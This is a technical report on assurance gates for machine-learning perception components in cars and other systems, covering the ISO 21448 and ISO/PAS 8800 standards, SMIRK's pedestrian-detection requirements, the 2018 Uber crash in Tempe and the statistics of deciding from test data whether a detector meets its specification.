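# Assurance gates for AI perception: how a system that fails its specification is stopped

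## What an assurance gate is and where it can stop a perception system

An assurance gate is a decision point that permits, restricts or stops the use of a component, depending on the evidence that the component meets its specification. This report covers gates for perception components, the parts of a car, an aircraft or a medical device that turn sensor data into statements about the surroundings or about an image. These components are usually trained neural networks. No standard defines the term "assurance gate". Engineers speak of readiness reviews, release approval, runtime monitoring and operating restrictions, which are separate practices carried out by different people. Grouping them makes it easier to see what each one lacks.

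### What the component does, and how it fails

*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes an autonomous system as a loop of four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. In its example of the first two steps, a barometer measures air pressure, and the system computes altitude from the pressure, correcting for temperature and weather. The measured and computed properties together form the system's world model, which every later step uses.

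A perception component performs the "understand" step on much harder input. In a car, it turns camera frames into "a pedestrian is 40 metres ahead". *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023) gives an aviation example, in which a neural network serves as a sensor for an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself. In a medical device, a network might mark part of a scan as a suspected tumour. If the component's output is wrong, even a planner that works correctly will act on it.

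The network learns this ability from examples. Nobody writes a rule for what a pedestrian looks like, so there is no rule to check for missing cases. A pedestrian detector trained and tested mostly on daytime images might find nearly everyone by day but miss people at dusk. The camera and processor would still be working, and the software would be running as its developers shipped it.

In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) trained three detectors of different design on two sets of search-and-rescue drone images, then darkened the test images in steps. At the darkest step, less than a twentieth of the light remained, which they describe as a dim dusk exposure, well short of darkness. Recall, the share of the people present that a detector finds, fell to exactly zero for all three detectors on both sets. Rain reduced the same detectors' recall by at most 11% on one of those sets.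 The study was small, used synthetic darkening and ran on a single consumer graphics card, but a check on 300 real night images found only 2 of 759 people. The failure was also silent, because a detector that misses everyone in a frame gives the same output as it would for an empty frame.

Crash data from ordinary roads show a milder version of the problem. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, compared cars with and without automatic braking for pedestrians. The equipped cars had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall but no advantage at night on roads without streetlights, according to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022). Kelley Blue Book's account of the same study gives reductions of 32% in daylight and 33% at dawn and dusk under artificial light. These figures reflect the combined performance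 of headlights, sensors, software and brakes, so they don't show that the detector alone caused the loss. The loss is not inevitable. When IIHS introduced a night test later that year, four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating, while more than half earned a basic score or no credit, as IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reports.

### Malfunction and insufficiency

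Safety engineering for cars long concentrated on malfunctions, such as a loose cable, a flipped memory bit, or code that doesn't handle a zero divisor. The standard for this is ISO 26262. It covers functional safety, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems.

ISO 21448, a second standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), covers cases like the dusk detector, where nothing malfunctions. It deals with "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, and describes two kinds of functional insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in the developers' requirements, such as an uncommon road sign that nobody listed. A performance insufficiency is a limit in what the technology can do, such as the range of a sensor. Either can have no effect until a triggering condition activates it. In ISO's example,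 an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the motorway. For the pedestrian detector, dusk is the triggering condition and poor performance in low light is the insufficiency. If the requirements never mentioned low light, there is also an insufficiency of specification.

ISO acknowledges that insufficiencies could be classed as systematic faults, but distinguishes the two because ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe and looks for deviations from it. A detector that does what its developers built it to do, and still misses people, doesn't deviate from its intended function. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) makes the same point about methods. The usual software checks for pointer errors or division by zero remain useful for the platform that runs a model, but they are poor at finding limits inside the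 trained model itself.

Burton describes the path to harm as a chain. Limits in the training data or the model's architecture leave an insufficiency in the model. A triggering input exposes it, and the model produces a wrong output. Later processing, such as a plausibility check, fails to compensate for the error, and the system acts unsafely. Engineers can intervene at each link, during design or operation.

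Malfunctions and insufficiencies differ in the evidence they give someone building a gate. Many malfunctions leave a trace in the machine, such as missing sensor data or a checksum that doesn't match. An insufficiency may leave none, so the evidence has to come from tests under the triggering condition, a second measurement, or accidents. ISO 21448 therefore extends past the design phase. It covers functional restrictions and a recommendation for release, and the 2022 edition added a clause on operation after the function reaches customers. ISO currently lists that edition as due for revision.

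### The conditions, the requirements and the argument

Three documents define what a gate checks. The operational design domain (ODD) states the conditions in which the system may operate. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that may drive only within a set area, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. The standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sets out a taxonomy and a format for describing an ODD.

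The specification states what the component must achieve within those conditions. "Detect a pedestrian in the road" will not do, as Burton points out. Someone has to say what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and how far hidden, and how many misses in a row the system can tolerate before it does something dangerous. (Turning these into figures is a task of its own.) Burton writes the result as a contract between assumptions and guarantees:

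for every input *i*: if *A*(*i*) holds, then *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*)) must hold.

Here *A* stands for the assumptions about the surroundings and the technical system, *M*(*i*) is the output for input *i*, and *G* is the guarantee that the output must satisfy. No one can prove this for every possible image, so developers estimate how often the guarantee holds and compare the estimate with a minimum.

If the contract's assumptions include daylight, a pedestrian missed at dusk does not breach the contract, because the "if" part is false. The component is within specification even though it missed a pedestrian in the road. If the assumptions include dusk, the same miss counts against the component, and enough such misses put it out of specification. A gate based only on test results will catch the second case but not the first, so it must also establish that the assumptions still hold. Burton's paper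 does not cover this check, but University of York's *Defining the operating environment* does. Developers have to show that the vehicle is safe within its operating conditions, that it detects when those conditions end, and that it then reaches a safe state.

The safety case brings these together in a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. McDermid and colleagues intend it to support the decision whether to deploy, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) adds that developers must maintain it for as long as the system operates. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) found that safety cases for automated driving set requirements for the whole vehicle, that newer proposals argue about the perception component on its own, and that no argument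 connects the two. Without that connection, a component can pass its gate on a figure that has little to do with the car's risk of hitting someone.

Regulators have recently put much weight on such arguments. In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists them as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that the rules centre on a safety case and an audited safety management system. According to the session report at GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained when the drafts came before the forum in March that they relied more on these, and on monitoring in service, than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. That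 is sensible for a technology whose failures no fixed list of tests will cover, but it leaves somebody to decide when an argument has failed, which a pass/fail test would have settled in advance.

### The six parts of a gate

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey and framework for robots and other machines that act physically, lists what engineers should specify for each condition they monitor: the assumption, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and the authority responsible. Elsewhere it adds a sixth part, a rule for resuming. For the dusk detector, the six parts might read as follows.

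- **Condition checked:** there is enough light for the detector to find pedestrians at the required distance.
- **Evidence:** a light reading several times a second, backed by test results from dusk footage.
- **Threshold:** the lowest light level at which the detector passed its tests.
- **Response and deadline:** the car slows down, and does so before its stopping distance exceeds the distance at which the detector still works.
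- **Authority:** the car's software for the immediate response, and a named safety manager for anything longer.
- **Condition for resuming:** the light has returned and the responsible authority has renewed its permission.

The framework is a proposal and includes no trial comparing systems with and without these parts. Its list concerns monitoring during operation, although the same parts also fit a release decision or a recall fairly well. The case for it rests mostly on the foreseeable problems when a part is missing. Without a deadline, an alarm may come too late for any safe response. Without a condition for resuming, the system either stays off permanently or comes back when somebody finds the restriction inconvenient. The IIHS study is an example of evidence without authority. The institute had real crash data on a clear triggering condition but no power to restrict any car. It could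 design a new test and publish ratings, which may well improve the next generation of vehicles but do not amount to a gate.

### Three places, three outcomes

A gate can act before release, during operation, or across a fleet already in service. The release gate determines whether a new version, or a new area of use, may enter service. The runtime gate automatically rejects an output or changes the system's behaviour during operation. The field gate uses data from systems in service to restrict or withdraw an approved component. The new UN rules require evidence at the release and field stages. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show before deployment that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and must monitor and report its performance afterwards.

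The places where a gate can stop a system differ mainly in the evidence available. Before release, testers have images labeled with the correct answers, so they can count misses, but only under the conditions they thought to test. During operation, the correct answers aren't available, so a runtime monitor has to rely on indirect evidence, such as the light level or signs that an image is unlike the training data. A fleet produces real outcomes, including injuries, under real conditions, some of which nobody foresaw.

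At each place the result can be to permit, to restrict or to stop.

| | Permit | Restrict | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Release gate** | The new detector enters service | It enters service for daylight only | The old version stays in use |
| **Runtime gate** | The car drives on | The car slows as the light fades | The car seeks a minimal risk condition |
| **Field gate** | The fleet continues | The operator ends night driving until a fix is ready | The operator or a regulator withdraws the version |

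*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* has a fourth option, to escalate. Escalation passes the decision to someone else, who then faces the same three.

The main remedy in this literature is to restrict how a system is used. The University of York advises developers who cannot demonstrate enough safety within the ODD to narrow it. Burton expects that for many applications no convincing argument will be possible until developers expect less of the system. Restriction can preserve the benefits of a system where it works. Withdrawing the braking systems because they fail on unlit roads would also lose the reduction of about a third that they achieve in daylight. But that reasoning depends on a driver who is also watching the road. A driverless car has no such driver, so the same weakness is a reason to keep it off unlit roads after dark. A restriction also needs a boundary that a machine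 or a person can enforce, so a "daylight only" rule has to specify when daylight ends.

### When stopping is the hazard

Stopping a system is not guaranteed to be safe. ISO defines a minimal risk condition as a vehicle state that reduces risk when the trip cannot be completed, but does not necessarily remove it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* goes further and states that no response is universally safe. A robot that halts while it is balancing, or while it supports a person, can cause the injury that the halt was meant to prevent.

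Stopping a car can shift the danger from some people to others, most plainly at a railway crossing. On 7 January 2026 a Waymo driverless taxi stopped on light-rail tracks in Phoenix with trains approaching from both directions. The passenger fled, and the car then reversed along the tracks, according to IBTimes UK's *Local Films Daring Escape as Waymo Self-Driving Car Hits Train Tracks* (2026). Whatever the cause of that stop, a car halted on the rails no longer endangers a pedestrian ahead of it but does endanger its passenger and the people on the train.

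In March 2026 an empty Waymo stopped between the barrier and the tracks at a crossing in Austin while a train went past. The Independent's *Terrifying moment Waymo stops between railway tracks and stop arm* (2026) put the gap at inches. Waymo told the newspaper that the car had made a controlled stop more than 2.5 metres before the tracks, after the crossing lights came on. If Waymo's figure is right, the car stopped short of the hazard, but on the wrong side of the barrier.

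So a runtime gate has to respond by getting the car clear of the crossing before stopping it. The car needs some working perception to do this, but the gate has acted because its perception is in doubt. Designers can give the fallback its own sensors, or set the threshold so that the gate acts while the detector is still adequate for a short, slow drive to a safer place. The traditional alternative is to hand control to a person, but McDermid and colleagues devote a whole phase of their safety process to situations outside the approved domain where a handover is impracticable or unethical.

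The balance differs between applications. If a search drone's detector switches off at dusk, someone has to look through the footage by eye, which is slow, but the operator at least knows that nobody has searched those frames yet.

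## Writing a specification that a perception component can fail

A gate can stop a component for breaking a requirement only if the requirement is written so that a test can show the component broke it. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a requirement that is not written this way: when lane markings are visible, the lane detector shall output their positions to the lane tracker. This works for conventional software, which either does it or doesn't. A neural network does it most of the time, with some error, and probably better in sun than in rain. The requirement sets no limit on any of this, so no test result can show that the network has failed.

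SMIRK, an open-source emergency-braking system for pedestrians, has numerical requirements. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published the system and the safety case for its perception component in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). They built the safety case with AMLAS, a University of York process for assuring machine-learning components. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and they warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

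### From a hazard to a number

SMIRK's radar detects objects ahead. When it predicts a collision within four seconds, the system passes the latest camera image to a neural network, which checks whether the object is a pedestrian. If the network classifies it as one and two further checks don't reject the result, the car brakes at full power.

The whole system is required to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Violating this requirement creates one of two hazards. The car may fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it may brake for nothing, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but one that the driver can still control by braking. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver has no chance to counteract it.

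The component's six performance requirements, listed below, apply to pedestrians on or close to the road once the radar has predicted a collision within four seconds.

| What the requirement covers | Limit | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in identifying pedestrians | at least 93% | within 80 m |
| Missed pedestrians | at most 7% | within 50 m |
| False positives per image | at most 0.1% | within 80 m |
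| Five-image sequences with a pedestrian missed more than once | at most 1% | within 80 m |
| Error in a pedestrian's position | at most 50 cm | within 80 m |
| Processing speed | at least 10 images per second | any |

The limit on false positives is 70 times tighter than the limit on misses because the driver can compensate for a missed pedestrian but not for a sudden stop caused by a false positive. Without a driver, a 7% miss rate would be much harder to defend.

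The 80-metre range fits SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, at which a car covers 78 metres in four seconds. Other numbers come from earlier work. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) chose 50 metres as the distance in which a car at 60 km/h can stop comfortably, assuming that it loses 20 km/h per second. At constant braking, those figures give only 25 metres, so the limit is more cautious than its stated basis. They judged 50 cm to be a sufficient safety margin, without a calculation.

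They also introduced the rule that the component may miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame in five, because the software that receives its output ignores changes lasting a single frame. Their camera takes 30 images a second, so five frames last a sixth of a second. SMIRK keeps the rule's wording but works at 10 images a second, so five frames last half a second, three times as long. A car at 70 km/h travels almost 10 metres in that time.

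### Two limits that do not fit together

A component could meet the 7% limit on misses and still break the sequence rule. One miss in five frames is exactly 20%, which the rule allows, so a sequence breaks the rule when it contains two or more misses. If the component misses a pedestrian in each frame with probability *p*, and the misses are independent, the chance of a bad sequence is:

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ − 5*p*(1 − *p*)⁴

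The first subtracted term is the chance of no misses, and the second is the chance of exactly one. With *p* = 0.07 the result is 4.25%, more than four times the 1% allowed. The miss rate would have to fall to about 3.3% to meet that limit.

The comparison isn't quite exact, because the 7% limit applies within 50 metres and the sequence rule within 80. The 7% limit doesn't cover misses between 50 and 80 metres, where pedestrians take up fewer pixels. The 93% accuracy requirement does extend to 80 metres, but it also allows a miss rate of roughly 7%. The sequence rule is therefore stricter, and a developer who designs to the 7% figure will probably fail it.

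Real misses are rarely independent. If a lamp post hides somebody in one frame, it will probably still hide them a tenth of a second later. Suppose the component misses a pedestrian in either all five frames of a sequence or none. A 7% miss rate then makes 7% of sequences bad, and the component would need a miss rate of 1% to meet the rule. But a component that misses exactly every fifteenth frame has a miss rate of 6.7% and no bad sequences. The per-frame rate is therefore a poor measure of how long a pedestrian stays undetected, which is what matters for braking.

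SMIRK's misses came in clusters. The tested component missed about 2% of pedestrians within 80 metres. If those misses were independent, under 0.4% of sequences would be in breach, but Borg and colleagues measured 2.3%. Their results tables compare this with a limit of 3%, although the written requirement allows only 1%, so the component meets the limit in the tables but fails the requirement. A gate needs a single threshold that is set before the results are known.

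### What an average leaves out

An overall miss rate can also hide a condition in which the component doesn't work at all. Suppose 95% of the test images show daylight, and the component misses 2% of the pedestrians in them. The other 5% show dusk, and there it misses everyone, as the search-and-rescue detectors in *AegisBench* did. The overall miss rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 100% = 6.9%, so the component still meets the 7% limit.

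Gauerhof and colleagues found a less extreme version in a network they trained on public video of pedestrians. Its log-average miss rate, which averages the share of people missed across settings for how readily the network reports somebody, was 29% for all pedestrians taller than 50 pixels. The rate was 8% for unobstructed people between 100 and 200 pixels tall and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. Smaller figures are mostly people further away, and the car has to recognise people from 50 metres, so the network does worst where the requirement matters most. Pedestrians stood very close to the car in most of the images, which can also make the average look better than it should.

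The remedy is to apply the limit separately to each group and condition. SMIRK has four further requirements of this kind. The component must perform as required in every situation within its ODD, and must identify pedestrians whatever their upright pose, size or appearance. Borg and colleagues therefore reported separate results for children, men, women, runners, walkers and people partly outside the picture. But "irrespective of size" sets no numerical limit, so one assessor might treat a somewhat higher miss rate for children as a failure and another might treat it as normal variation. Stating the 7% limit for each group would resolve this, but would require enough test images of each.

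Shahbeigi and colleagues similarly divide the ODD by condition into partial operational domains, such as a highway in sunshine and the same highway in rain, and attach requirements to each one. Developers add domains until the domains together cover every condition that affects the network. Those conditions include road surface but probably not air temperature, and developers have to record what they leave out.

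### Tracing the number back to the hazard

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles, calls for developers to justify their requirements. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a guide from the British standards body BSI, explains how. Developers must link each requirement to a safety requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of poor performance. They must give every test case a pass/fail criterion. They must also tell the team responsible for the surrounding system if the AI does not fully meet a requirement, or meets it only for some inputs. This last duty matters a good deal for a gate, because the people who could ban driving in thick fog often don't know that the network fails in it.

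Hawkins works through the case of a car that has to recognise stop signs:

1. A safety analysis of the vehicle sets how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles.
2. Dividing by the number of signs on such a distance gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign.
3. The camera sees each sign in many frames, so the system's architect decides how many detections the car needs before it can respond safely.
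4. The car's speed and its worst-case braking determine how far away those detections must happen.

The component must therefore detect stop signs correctly in 95% of frames within 80 metres and place them within 1.2 metres of their true position. A third requirement limits false detections. Hawkins then turns all three into a minimum mean average precision of 0.90. This score reflects how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are right and how well its boxes fit. The detector must reach the minimum across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign.

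The example gives no figure for the tolerable misses per 1,000 miles, so a reader cannot check that the steps lead to 95%. The single score is a bigger worry because a detector can make up for missed signs with better-fitting boxes or fewer false detections, neither of which helps a car that drives through a stop sign. Hawkins acknowledges that developers must show that 0.90 satisfies all three original requirements. It would be safer to keep those three as conditions of the gate and use the score to choose between candidate networks.

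The York study by Shahbeigi and colleagues does publish its numbers. Its subject is a function that keeps a car in the centre of its lane on a US highway, at 31 metres per second. The car must stay within the safe drivable area, with a probability of failure below 10⁻⁸ per hour. For perception, this becomes a limit on error: the estimate of the car's sideways position may not be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 frames in a row, except with a probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The requirements for the network itself are an accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910 and precision above 0.995. (Precision is the share of detections that are correct.)

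The step from 143 frames to an accuracy figure also depends heavily on whether errors are independent. The study requires the chance of errors persisting through all 143 frames to be below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. If errors were independent, a network that was wrong in 86% of frames would meet that requirement, which is absurd. Shahbeigi and colleagues therefore assume that each error makes the next more likely, with a growth factor of 1.05, and arrive at an error rate of at most 2.7%, or an accuracy of at least 0.973. This model is rough. Letting the error probability grow by 5% with each frame and multiplying over the 143 frames reproduces the 2.7%, but the probability then passes 1 about halfway through.

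The study sets its final requirement at 0.889 instead of the calculated 0.973, which allows four times as many errors. It says this balances the calculation against safeguards elsewhere in the system and the results of offline validation. That may be reasonable, but the study gives no figures for either. A network with an accuracy of 0.90 would meet the final requirement but not the calculated bound on which it is based.

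The limit on position is also flawed, because it requires the mean squared error to be less than 0.66 metres, but squared error is measured in square metres. If the limit is read as 0.66 square metres, it permits a typical error of 0.81 metres, more than the 0.66 metres it is supposed to protect. The exercise is still useful, because the study publishes its chain of reasoning and anyone can find these gaps. They would have been harder to see if it had stated only "accuracy at least 0.889", which looks precise.

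The study also proposes a fixed form for such requirements, with slots for the context, the condition, the metric, the acceptance criterion, the number of inputs, the probability of failure and the confidence. SMIRK's sequence rule fills the first six with a distance, a radar trigger, a count of misses, a limit of one miss, a window of five frames and a 1% allowance. It has no confidence level, so it doesn't specify how sure the testers must be that the true failure rate is under 1%.

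### A good component in an unsafe system

Meeting the specification doesn't make the car safe. In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, SMIRK's component recognised the person in the first possible frame every time, but the car still hit two people. One started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. The brakes had hardly any time to act, and no improvement to the network would have changed that. Preventing such a collision requires a limit on something other than the network, perhaps the car's speed.

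A component can also fail its specification without creating a hazard. SMIRK's testers count a detection as correct only if the area shared by the network's box and the true outline is at least half of their combined area. A box with less overlap counts as a false positive even if it contains a person. Without its filter for unfamiliar images, the network exceeded the limit on false positives, and about half of those false positives were detections of children, mostly far away. Braking for a child is the right response, so those detections did not create the hazard that the limit was meant to prevent.

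Context also changes how much harm an error does. Shahbeigi and colleagues point out that missing a pedestrian on the pavement may hardly matter, while missing one in the car's path can be catastrophic. A plain miss rate counts both the same. SMIRK partly avoids this by counting only people on or near the road, and only after the radar has predicted a collision. Without such a condition, many of the misses that a specification allows will involve people who were never in danger, and a component can improve its score without making anybody safer.

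### The pedestrian who was not in the specification

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car was travelling at 45 mph and that its automated system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The system tracked her until the crash but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

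The car's sensors had enough range. KPBS (2019) reported that it had radar, lidar and a camera, and at that speed 5.6 seconds corresponds to more than 100 metres. The car would therefore have met a requirement to detect any obstacle within 80 metres. But the design made no provision for somebody crossing where she did. Smart Cities Dive summarised the finding as a system that was not programmed to react to jaywalkers. The system kept changing its classification of her and recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

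If the specification had covered only pedestrians at crossings, the testers would have collected footage of people at crossings, and this component might have scored well enough to pass the gate. A gate during operation would not have caught the failure either. A light sensor can check an assumption about daylight, but to check the assumption that people cross only at crossings, the car has to recognise a person crossing somewhere else, which this component could not do.

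The gap in the design was only part of the cause. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road; she was looking at her phone. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, and had designed its system to leave hard emergency braking to the operator. The investigators faulted Uber for not adequately managing the risk from its system's known kinds of limitation, including the failure to classify a pedestrian crossing away from an intersection and predict their path.

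Fortune (2019) reported that Uber later told the NTSB its revised software would have identified the pedestrian and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber made this claim after it knew which case to fix. If the claim is right, the problem was solvable with the sensors the car already had, once somebody had made solving it a requirement.

### Can anyone specify perception?

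The Tempe crash seems to support a more general objection, that any specification of perception will be incomplete. If developers could fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, they could program the detector directly instead of training a network. A gate that relies on a specification will therefore miss whatever the developers didn't think of.

The objection is right that specifications are incomplete, but they are still useful because a gate can stop a component for breaking one requirement even if a hundred others are missing. A failed test is therefore much stronger evidence than a passed one. There are three ways to narrow the gap, though none closes it completely.

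Developers can write partial specifications, which state something that must be true of any correct output without defining a pedestrian. In SMIRK, for example, a set of rules checks that a detection is physically plausible before the car brakes, such as that the pedestrian isn't flying. The car can apply these rules on the road because they don't require knowing the correct answer. They work better against false detections than against misses, since an empty output breaks very few of them. A rule that people don't vanish between frames would catch some misses, but not a person the network never detected.

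Developers can also restrict the ODD until the specification can cover it. SMIRK operates on rural single-lane roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at constant speed. Even with these restrictions, the safety case for its perception component contains 34 separate pieces of documentation and evidence. Developers can exclude snow from an ODD, but they can't exclude every place where somebody might step off the pavement. Gauerhof and colleagues assume, to keep their example concrete, that pedestrians cross only at the crossing. That is acceptable in a worked example, but it is the same gap as in Tempe, and the operator of a real system can't control where pedestrians cross.

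The third approach is to specify the data. A team that can't define a pedestrian can still list which pedestrians the network must learn from, at which distances and in what weather, and then check the dataset against that list. When Gauerhof and colleagues did this for the public videos they had used, they found no running pedestrians, no people with disabilities, and no fog, although their ODD included fog. They also found very few images from as far away as 50 metres, the distance at which the car has to decide. The data failed its specification, and a developer could have found this out before training a network.

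Gauerhof and colleagues had asked for a "sufficient range" of pedestrians and conditions. Borg and colleagues adopted these requirements but deliberately removed the word "sufficient", asking instead for every type of pedestrian in the ODD, at speeds from standing still to 15 km/h and at distances from 10 to 100 metres. Someone can check that list for gaps. But Borg and colleagues took their pedestrian types from the simulator's catalogue, in which every child is a boy and every road worker is a man, so a data set could fully meet the requirement without containing any girls.

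## Deciding from test data whether the specification is met

Suppose testers put a pedestrian detector through 1,000 encounters, each with a different person in a different place, and it misses the person in 80 of them. This 8% miss rate is above the 7% the specification allows, but a detector with a true miss rate of exactly 7% would miss 80 or more people in about 12% of such tests, so the result could be due to chance.

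The gate's next step depends on the burden of proof. If the gate requires proof of compliance, nobody may use the detector until the data show that its miss rate is below 7%. If it requires proof of failure, use continues until the data show that the rate is above 7%. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) describes both as hypothesis tests and warns that failing to prove a vehicle unsafe does not prove it safe.

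### The same data, two decisions

Both rules use a confidence bound. If *X* is the number of misses in 1,000 encounters, the upper bound *U* and the lower bound *L* are the miss rates that solve:

P(*X* ≤ 80 | *U*) = 0.05 and P(*X* ≥ 80 | *L*) = 0.05

The solutions are *U* = 9.56% and *L* = 6.63%. There would be less than a 5% chance of seeing 80 or fewer misses if the true rate were above 9.56%, or of seeing 80 or more if it were below 6.63%. Proof of compliance requires an upper bound below 7%, so a gate that requires such proof blocks the detector. The lower bound is not above 7% either, so the data don't prove failure, and a gate that blocks only on proof of failure lets the detector through.

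| Misses in 1,000 encounters | Gate demands proof of compliance | Gate demands proof of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 56 or fewer | Permit | Permit |
| 57 to 84 | Block | Permit |
| 85 or more | Block | Block |

The middle row covers a wide enough range of results that the choice of gate matters. A gate that requires proof of compliance would block a compliant detector with a true miss rate of 6% about two times in three. If the true rate were 8%, the detector would not comply, but a gate that requires proof of failure would still let it through about seven times in ten. More data narrows the range. If the testers had planned 2,000 encounters and counted 160 misses, the lower bound would be just above 7% and both gates would block the detector.

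The choice also affects how much testing a developer wants to do. Under proof of failure, a short test favors the developer. With only ten encounters, three misses are needed to show that the miss rate is above 7%, so a detector that misses one person in five would pass about two times in three. Under proof of compliance, the developer has to collect enough data to pass. This is a strong reason to require proof of compliance before release, when the developer controls the testing.

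### Failures too rare to count

The simplest proof of compliance is a test with no misses at all. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of *n* encounters without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to α, the accepted risk of passing a detector that is only just out of specification, gives:

*n* = ln(α) / ln(1 − *p*)

At 95% confidence, α is 0.05, and a 7% limit requires 42 encounters. A limit of one in 10,000 requires 29,956. For small limits, the required number is about 3/*p*, so a limit ten times stricter requires about ten times as many encounters.

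A zero-miss test needs few encounters when the limit is loose, but it rejects many good detectors. SMIRK's network missed about 2% of pedestrians. A detector with that miss rate has only a 43% chance of completing 42 encounters without a miss. Planners can instead allow one miss in 66 encounters, as long as they decide this before the test. This raises the detector's chance of passing to 62%.

For severe failures, the amount of testing required becomes impractical. The York lane-keeping study set a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. Proving this by driving would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or some 34,000 years for one car. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, give a figure for deaths. US drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, and showing that an automated car is no worse would take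 275 million miles without a fatal event.

Simulation can supply the volume of test data needed if the simulator is realistic, but the limits are still demanding. Myers and Saigol consider a limit of one severe outcome per 10 million simulated runs. A system exactly at that limit has a 37% chance of completing 10 million runs without a severe outcome, so a clean result doesn't show at the 95% level that a system meets the limit. Two severe outcomes, twice the permitted rate, don't show that it fails either. Myers and Saigol put the probability of that result at 0.18, but this is the chance of exactly two. The test should use the chance of two or more, which is 0.26. Their conclusion still holds, and even three severe outcomes wouldn't show failure at the 95% level.

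The burden of proof therefore matters most for rare failures. If the limit is one miss in 10,000 encounters and the test covers 1,000, a gate that blocks only on proof of failure would need two misses to block a detector. A detector ten times worse than the limit would then stay in use about three times in four. Testing alone can rarely prove compliance with such a limit, and a test that does not prove failure is very weak evidence of compliance.

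Myers and Saigol suggest watching less serious events instead, such as how often the car cuts into its safety margins. They rely on a workplace safety principle that minor and major accidents tend to rise and fall together. That may hold for a car that follows too closely, but it is less convincing for a perception gap like the one in Tempe, where a system that may look fine in ordinary traffic fails in an unusual situation.

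Designers can also split the requirement between two channels. If a camera and a radar each miss one person in 10,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in 100 million encounters. Each channel then needs only 29,956 test encounters without a miss. But if just 1% of the camera's misses have a cause that also makes the radar miss the person, both fail together about once in a million encounters, 100 times as often as planned. Designers who rely on this saving in test data therefore also need evidence that the misses are independent.

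### What the calculation takes for granted

The formulas rely on three assumptions that are easily violated: the encounters are independent, the testers check a single hypothesis only once, and the test resembles the driving the car will do.

Frames from the same encounter are not independent, so counting each one as a separate trial overstates the evidence. At SMIRK's 10 images per second, 4.2 seconds of video of one clearly visible pedestrian gives 42 frames without a miss, which would be enough under the formula to demonstrate a 7% limit. A standard correction divides the number of frames by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of frames per encounter and ρ is the correlation between them. With 50 frames and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 25.5, so the whole encounter counts as about two independent frames. Scoring each encounter once is simpler and safer. If many encounters come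 from the same drive, they share the same street and weather, so the drive is the better unit.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop the assumption that test results are independent by adding a second unknown, the chance that a failure follows a failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, modelled an assessor with varying degrees of doubt about independence and calculated the lowest confidence that the assessor's beliefs allowed. Assuming full independence gave the most optimistic result in their example. With any doubt, confidence rose at first as failure-free results accumulated, then fell towards zero, because a very long run of successes may only mean that conditions stayed easy.

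The second problem comes from testing many groups, which the specification should require. Suppose the detector is exactly at the limit in each of 20 groups of pedestrians, and proof of failure in any one group blocks it. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The usual remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of groups and test each at 0.25%. This protects the developer from false alarms but makes a real failure harder to prove.

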